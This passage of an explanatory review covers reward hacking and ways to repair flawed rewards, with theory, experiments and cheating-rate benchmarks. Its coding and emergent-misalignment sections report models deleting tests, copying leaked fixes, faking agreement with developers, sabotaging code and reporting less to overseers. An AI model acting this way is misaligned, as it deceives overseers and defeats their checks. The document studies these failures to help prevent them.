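Ng and colleagues also proved that any other addition may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A patch to a bad reward is supposed to change the best policy, and the additions that are guaranteed safe cannot do so. A developer whose reward has a harmful optimum must therefore use a patch without this guarantee and find out in some other way what the new optimum is.

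### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a reward function in a way that defeats its purpose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

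where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. In other words, some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. Rewarding only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

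Unhackable proxies become much rarer if the system can choose at random between behaviors. Suppose three behaviors have true values of 10, 5 and 0, and a patched proxy scores them 10, 9 and 0. A policy that picks the best behavior 60 percent of the time and the worst 40 percent has a true value of 6 on average and an average score of 6. Always picking the middle behavior has a true value of 5 but scores 9. The proxy is therefore hackable, even though it ranks the three behaviors correctly.

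Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can vary its probabilities freely, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't change this. If the system chooses from a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies exist, subject to a technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem.

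This is a strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A hackable proxy may never be hacked, because training may never find the harmful policy. The definition also counts cases that nobody would worry about. A dishwashing robot could ignore the dishes and solve climate change, which would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. The theorems assume a finite environment and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. The practical advice is for developers to test what a system has learned before deploying it, rather than trust the reward.

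*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which a proxy is hackable only if optimizing it gives a lower true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. An imperfect patch can therefore be good enough, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the rewards its method repairs can meet this standard.

### Missing goals, and the case for updating

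Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a reward that leaves out some of the things people care about. In one example, the designers of a recommender care about advertising revenue, meaningful interactions, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, but they compete for limited attention, so their squares can add up to no more than 100. The designers reward only revenue and interactions, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. With invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each goal, optimization might go like this:

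| Stage | Revenue | Interactions | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the total value rises and then falls below where it started. A company that tested only the early stage would see a real improvement.

The loss here is small because neither missing goal can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, the loss can be arbitrarily large for any reward that leaves out at least one goal. Roughly, pushing any goal further must eventually sacrifice more value than it adds, a missing goal must be able to get bad enough, and the system must keep optimizing the same proxy.

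But they also show that designers can avoid this outcome by updating the reward. At each step, designers should reward the goals that would add the most value for the resources used. At the start of the table, those goals are revenue and interactions. Midway, all four goals are equally worthwhile, and pushing revenue further would do harm. If revenue and interactions had already reached 6, designers should switch the reward to diversity and well-being.

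Such updates to the reward are guaranteed to help until the goals are about equally worthwhile, if three conditions hold. The system must not waste resources, so it gives up a goal missing from the reward only to gain on a rewarded one. It must change the world slowly compared with how often people update the reward. People must also remain able to change the reward or switch the system off.

This is the best theoretical argument for revising rewards repeatedly, but it requires more of developers than patching usually does. They must know how much every goal currently matters, including goals they left out because they could not measure them, whereas a patch responds to the last fault someone noticed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider having the system keep the missing goals constant, but it would need a way to protect things that nobody has listed.

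### Treating the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose changing how the system interprets a reward. Instead of taking it as a definition of what people want, the system treats it as evidence, and considers which situations the designer had in mind. The main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that work well in those situations:

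$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},\tilde M)\propto\exp\!\left(\beta\,{w^{*}}^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the set of weights the designer wrote, and $w^{*}$ is the set the designer truly wants. $\tilde M$ is the environment the designer had in mind, and $\tilde\phi$ summarizes the behavior that the written reward produces there, such as how much grass a robot crosses. A larger $\beta$ means more confidence in the designer. The system infers the range of true rewards that could explain the written one.

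The researchers tested inverse reward design on simulated maps. A designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target, without thinking of lava, but the test maps are 5 percent lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design infers that the designer could have written the same reward whether or not lava was dangerous, since the original map had none. It then plans for the worst case and goes around. The method worked reliably in simple versions but less well when the robot first had to sort terrain into known types, because it then had to infer the true reward from those types rather than from the raw sensor readings.

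This resembles Armstrong's idea of learning from patches. If every vase in the shop was white when the owner wrote the rule, the rule is not evidence that blue vases are expendable. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a related method that combines rewards a designer wrote separately for several environments.

The drawback of this caution is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features and that designers' errors follow a simple random pattern. A company that consistently gave engagement too much weight would violate the second assumption, and the system might treat that bias as evidence of what people want.

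### How far the comparison with feeds holds

Feeds and AI training both optimize a revised proxy, and either can meet all three preconditions for the nearest unblocked strategy. Clickbait on YouTube is a fairly good example. After YouTube stopped rewarding clicks on misleading thumbnails, some videos kept viewers waiting for a payoff that never came. Arbital notes that people often respond to a new law by doing the closest thing that is still legal, and some creators seem to have responded similarly to YouTube's formula.

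Much of the adaptation to a feed's ranking comes from people, who adapt slowly and care about their reputations. In AI training, the model itself adapts over a huge number of attempts, restrained only by what the reward and the rest of its training instill. A bad patch may therefore fail faster and more completely in AI training than in a feed.

AI developers have an important advantage in return, because the model adapts before release. They can examine it, discard it and train another, as OpenAI could have done when its testers had doubts about the flattering version of ChatGPT. Still, tests can miss a problem that appears only in difficult work. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of zero on standard tasks but 1.2 percent on harder versions with the same opportunities to cheat.

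The companies' commercial aims complicate the comparison further. If outrage persisted after a patch that Facebook had deliberately made mild, such as the weakened "bad for the world" model, that is little evidence that a stronger patch would have failed. Much of Facebook's record therefore shows what the company was willing to give up, not whether the problem was hard to patch. AI companies face similar temptations, but the theorems would hold even for a developer with no interest in profit.

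In both cases, it helps to look for the source of a high score before penalizing a particular behavior. In the chatbot example, all three flattering answers score well because users like flattery. Giving less weight to users' ratings and more to accuracy could lower all three scores, while penalizing the word "brilliant" lowers only one. Facebook did roughly this when it stopped rewarding "angry" reactions, which removed one reason that harmful posts scored well without requiring the company to identify each post first.

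Developers in both fields should also check what a patch moves to the top, because measuring a drop in the penalized behavior doesn't show what replaced it. In the chatbot example, the second patch would pass a test that counted only extravagant praise. To catch the problem, someone would have to read the new top-scoring answer or ask later whether the user's business had failed.

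## Experiments on repairing rewards in AI training

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their simulated bicycle for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

This fault was easy to repair because anyone who looked at the bicycle's path could see it, and nobody disagreed about where the goal was. More recent experiments deal with rewards whose faults are harder to see or to put into a formula.

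### Correcting what scored too high

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It starts from a reward that a person has written and goes through the same steps several times:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run this policy alongside a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations, and pair up the results.
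3. Ask people which run in each pair they prefer.
4. Learn a correction $g$ from all the answers so far, and add it to the written reward:

$$\hat r_{t+1}(s,a,s')=\hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g_t(s,a,s')$$

In the fourth step, which is the unusual one, the method is designed to leave both runs' scores alone if the written reward already ranks the pair correctly. If the reward ranks the pair wrongly, the method favors lowering the worse run's score over raising the better run's score.

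In one test environment, a robot has to water nine tomato plants, but it also gets reward whenever it stands at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. Suppose each plant and each step at the sprinkler is worth 1 point. A robot that spends 90 steps at the sprinkler scores 90, and a reference policy that waters three plants scores 3, but people prefer the run that waters the plants. Raising those three plants to 31 points each would give the preferred run the higher score, but the robot would then water the same three plants and go back to the sprinkler. Cutting the sprinkler's reward to zero would instead make the other six plants the best remaining source of points.

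The researchers tested the method in four simulations:

| Simulation | Fault in the written reward | Behavior it produced | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin doses | Puts the cost of treatment first | Cheap treatment at the expense of health | 1,521 |
| Highway merging | Rewards average speed | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
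| Tomato garden | Pays for standing at the sprinkler | The robot stays there | 361 |

The experiments compared the new method with five alternatives. Some learned a whole reward from preferences without using the written one, some learned a correction in other ways, and some kept the policy close to the reference policy. After two corrections, the new method was well ahead of all five in every simulation except highway merging, where it tied with learning from scratch. It eventually beat its reference policy in all four simulations. In a later check with nine independent runs of each method, no alternative did significantly better than the new method at any point after the first round of comparisons.

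Several of the alternatives replaced the original fault with a new one. In the tomato garden, a reward learned from scratch with 1,800 comparisons gave the robot credit every time it entered a square with a tomato, so it stayed in one square, much as the bicycle had gone around in circles. Another method compared only the robot's own trips to the sprinkler. The better trips passed more of the three plants on the way, so the method raised the reward for those plants, and the robot never explored the rest of the garden.

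Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not see such loops with their own method, but one of its repairs was sensitive to training time. The corrected insulin reward worked when they trained a new policy for about as long as they had during the repair. Much longer training made the results worse, presumably because the policy found behavior that had not appeared during the repair. They recommend training no longer than during the repair, which is a drawback for a developer who wants a more capable system.

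The main limitation is that the preferences came from a program that knew the true reward and made some random errors, not from people. Performance in the tomato garden fell when the researchers made the answers noisier, so that a comparison the program had gotten right 90 percent of the time came out right only 75 percent of the time. Human errors can also be systematic. If people tend to prefer flattery, as ChatGPT's users apparently did in 2025, more comparisons would train the correction to reward it.

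### Repeated rounds of human feedback

Companies that train chatbots usually train a *reward model* on people's choices between answers to predict which answer people would choose. Training the chatbot to raise the predicted score improves its answers for a while, then leads to *over-optimization*, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. A common response is to collect people's choices between the latest chatbot's answers, retrain the reward model, and train the chatbot again.

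Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether this helps. They used a language model with 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and ran four rounds. A much larger reward model played the part of the human judges, so they could measure the true score at every step. In each round, training maximized

$$R_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)}$$

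where $R_\phi$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, $\pi^{\text{sft}}$. With $\beta$ at 0.0001 the penalty was very weak. An average drift of 200 units, the point at which the first round's answers collapsed, cost only 0.02 points.

Over-optimization shrank from round to round. The reward model's scores moved closer to the true ones, and later rounds kept a positive true score even at large drifts. But the gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four rounds with every method the researchers tried.

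Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds made a large difference. It worked better than using only the newest preferences or a sample of fixed size, presumably because the old data contains the mistakes that earlier reward models made. Averaging several reward models could not replace pooling the data when the models were small, but it helped more when they were larger.

The other choice was which version of the chatbot to start each training round from. Going back to the original model each time was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last round's model, it over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model had improved. Starting from a blend of old and new models gave steady progress, but the worst runs still did not recover.

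These results assume that the judge is right. The experiment measured how well a reward model can come to match a fixed set of preferences, so it cannot show whether repeated feedback would correct a bias in those preferences.

### Loopholes in coding tasks

Code seems to offer a better reward because a program can check the result. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which developers take a public software project as it stood before someone fixed a bug, give the model a description of the bug, and run hidden tests on its solution. The model can earn the reward by fixing the bug, but also by deleting tests, writing code that handles only the tested inputs, or making the program exit early and report success. It may also be able to find the original fix and copy it.

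Developers who look for such copying keep finding new ways that models do it. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model working on the web framework Django retrieved the fix from the project's version history. Models also copied finished code from a folder of build files and from a parallel source directory. The developers removed all three sources, along with installed copies of the target projects, and protected the test files from tampering. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), one model downloaded a newer copy of the whole project from the internet, and another looked for a later release to compare with its own version.

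These were different models, so the results don't show a single model moving from one loophole to the next. But every route leads to a finished fix, so closing one leaves the others attractive, as the theory of patch resistance would predict. Besides leaked fixes, *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a model in 147 environments, lists problems with lookup tables and tasks in which a constant answer earned points.

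*MiMo-V2.6* describes a search for loopholes before training. A separate "hack agent" tries known exploits on each environment and looks for new ones. The developers fix what it finds, then run it again. This is more systematic than waiting for exploits to appear during training, but it can only find exploits within the hack agent's ability.

The tests also need repair. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had a model try to write wrong solutions that would still pass the tests. With one attempt per task, it succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. More attempts would probably expose more tasks with flawed tests.

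A stricter test can introduce a new fault by rejecting correct solutions, so the audit's repair process first runs each new test on the known correct fix. Then a language model judges the test, and the auditors check whether it blocks the exploit. The correct fix also helps check the attacks. In one part of the audit, 3 of 14 tasks that had looked exploitable passed only with the correct fix.

Most of these repairs remove an opportunity to cheat, and they seem to last longer than rules against particular tricks. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, which used social regulations instead of code, the model kept responding to new rules by searching for subtler loopholes. Penalizing the visible signs of a fault can also teach a model to hide it.

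### When cheating changes other behavior

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that a model that learns to exploit loopholes in coding tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments that the company had used in production. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent, including on the code for the study itself.

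The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterward the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it acts on its own with software tools. A company that tested only conversations would have concluded that the repair had worked. Safety training on more varied prompts worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, changed the description of the task and left the reward alone. The training instructions described exploiting the tests as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to other kinds of misbehavior. One explanation is that a model trained to cheat learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules only if the cheating goes against its instructions.

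This is good evidence that what a model learns depends on the meaning it attaches to a reward as well as on the score. It is weaker evidence of how often the problem arises, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of cheating and picked environments that allowed it. A later Anthropic study, from August 2026, found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Common interventions can also hide misbehavior "behind contextual triggers", according to the full title of *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Inoculation could conceivably do this too, if the model misbehaves when a user's request resembles the training instructions.

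### How often models cheat now

The best current comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026. It gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. These are some of the results, including four that InternetUA reports:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
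|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Their low rates show that current training methods don't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. It isn't possible to tell from the rates which repairs worked, because the models differ in many ways and the tracker measures only finished products. The spread among Google's models also suggests that a developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave.

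How often models cheat depends heavily on the tasks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from cybersecurity tests in which no prompt encouraged cheating. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 tests, or 14.1 percent, and that Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8 percent. The models did not always admit it when asked. AISI used a language model to read each run and treats its figures as lower bounds because this model can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in tasks so that a program, rather than a language model, can detect when a model uses one.

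If every task independently carried a 0.8 percent risk of cheating, an agent that completed 100 tasks would have about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once. The risk is probably not independent when agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated.

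Rejecting the cheat helped only partly, since 34 percent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer turned down a teammate's cheat. Agents also carried the habit to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen only an empty record. Developers therefore need to do more than catch a cheat if other agents can still read it.

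### Patching or starting again

None of these studies trains the same model on both a patched reward and one that people rewrote from a new specification, so they allow only an indirect comparison. The closest evidence comes from the reward-repair experiments, where correcting the written reward usually took far fewer preference comparisons than learning a new one. The written rewards were badly wrong in places but correct in many others, and starting again discarded the correct parts.

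Repairing a reward loses its advantage when the original has little worth keeping. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to repair a random reward in the tomato garden, their method did not reach near-optimal performance. They conclude that learning from scratch is probably better in such cases. When the written reward penalized something good, by subtracting points for watering three of the nine plants, the method still got close to the best result but needed more comparisons.

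A reward can also fail because it omits a goal. Zarov and colleagues trained teams of AI agents with a reward based on their shared results. The agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report problems to human overseers as training went on. The researchers suspect this happened because the reward gave no credit for reporting, but they have not tested that explanation. They plan to try adding a reward for reporting. This would be another patch, but adding a missing goal is closer to rewriting the specification than to banning a trick.

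However developers change the reward, they may need to replace the model trained on the old one. Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by returning to the original model and keeping all the feedback. The reward-repair method similarly learns each correction afresh from all the comparisons so far and restarts the policy before training it again. Starting over is expensive for a large language model, which gives developers a reason to continue training the model they already have, the approach that worked worst in Wolf's experiment.
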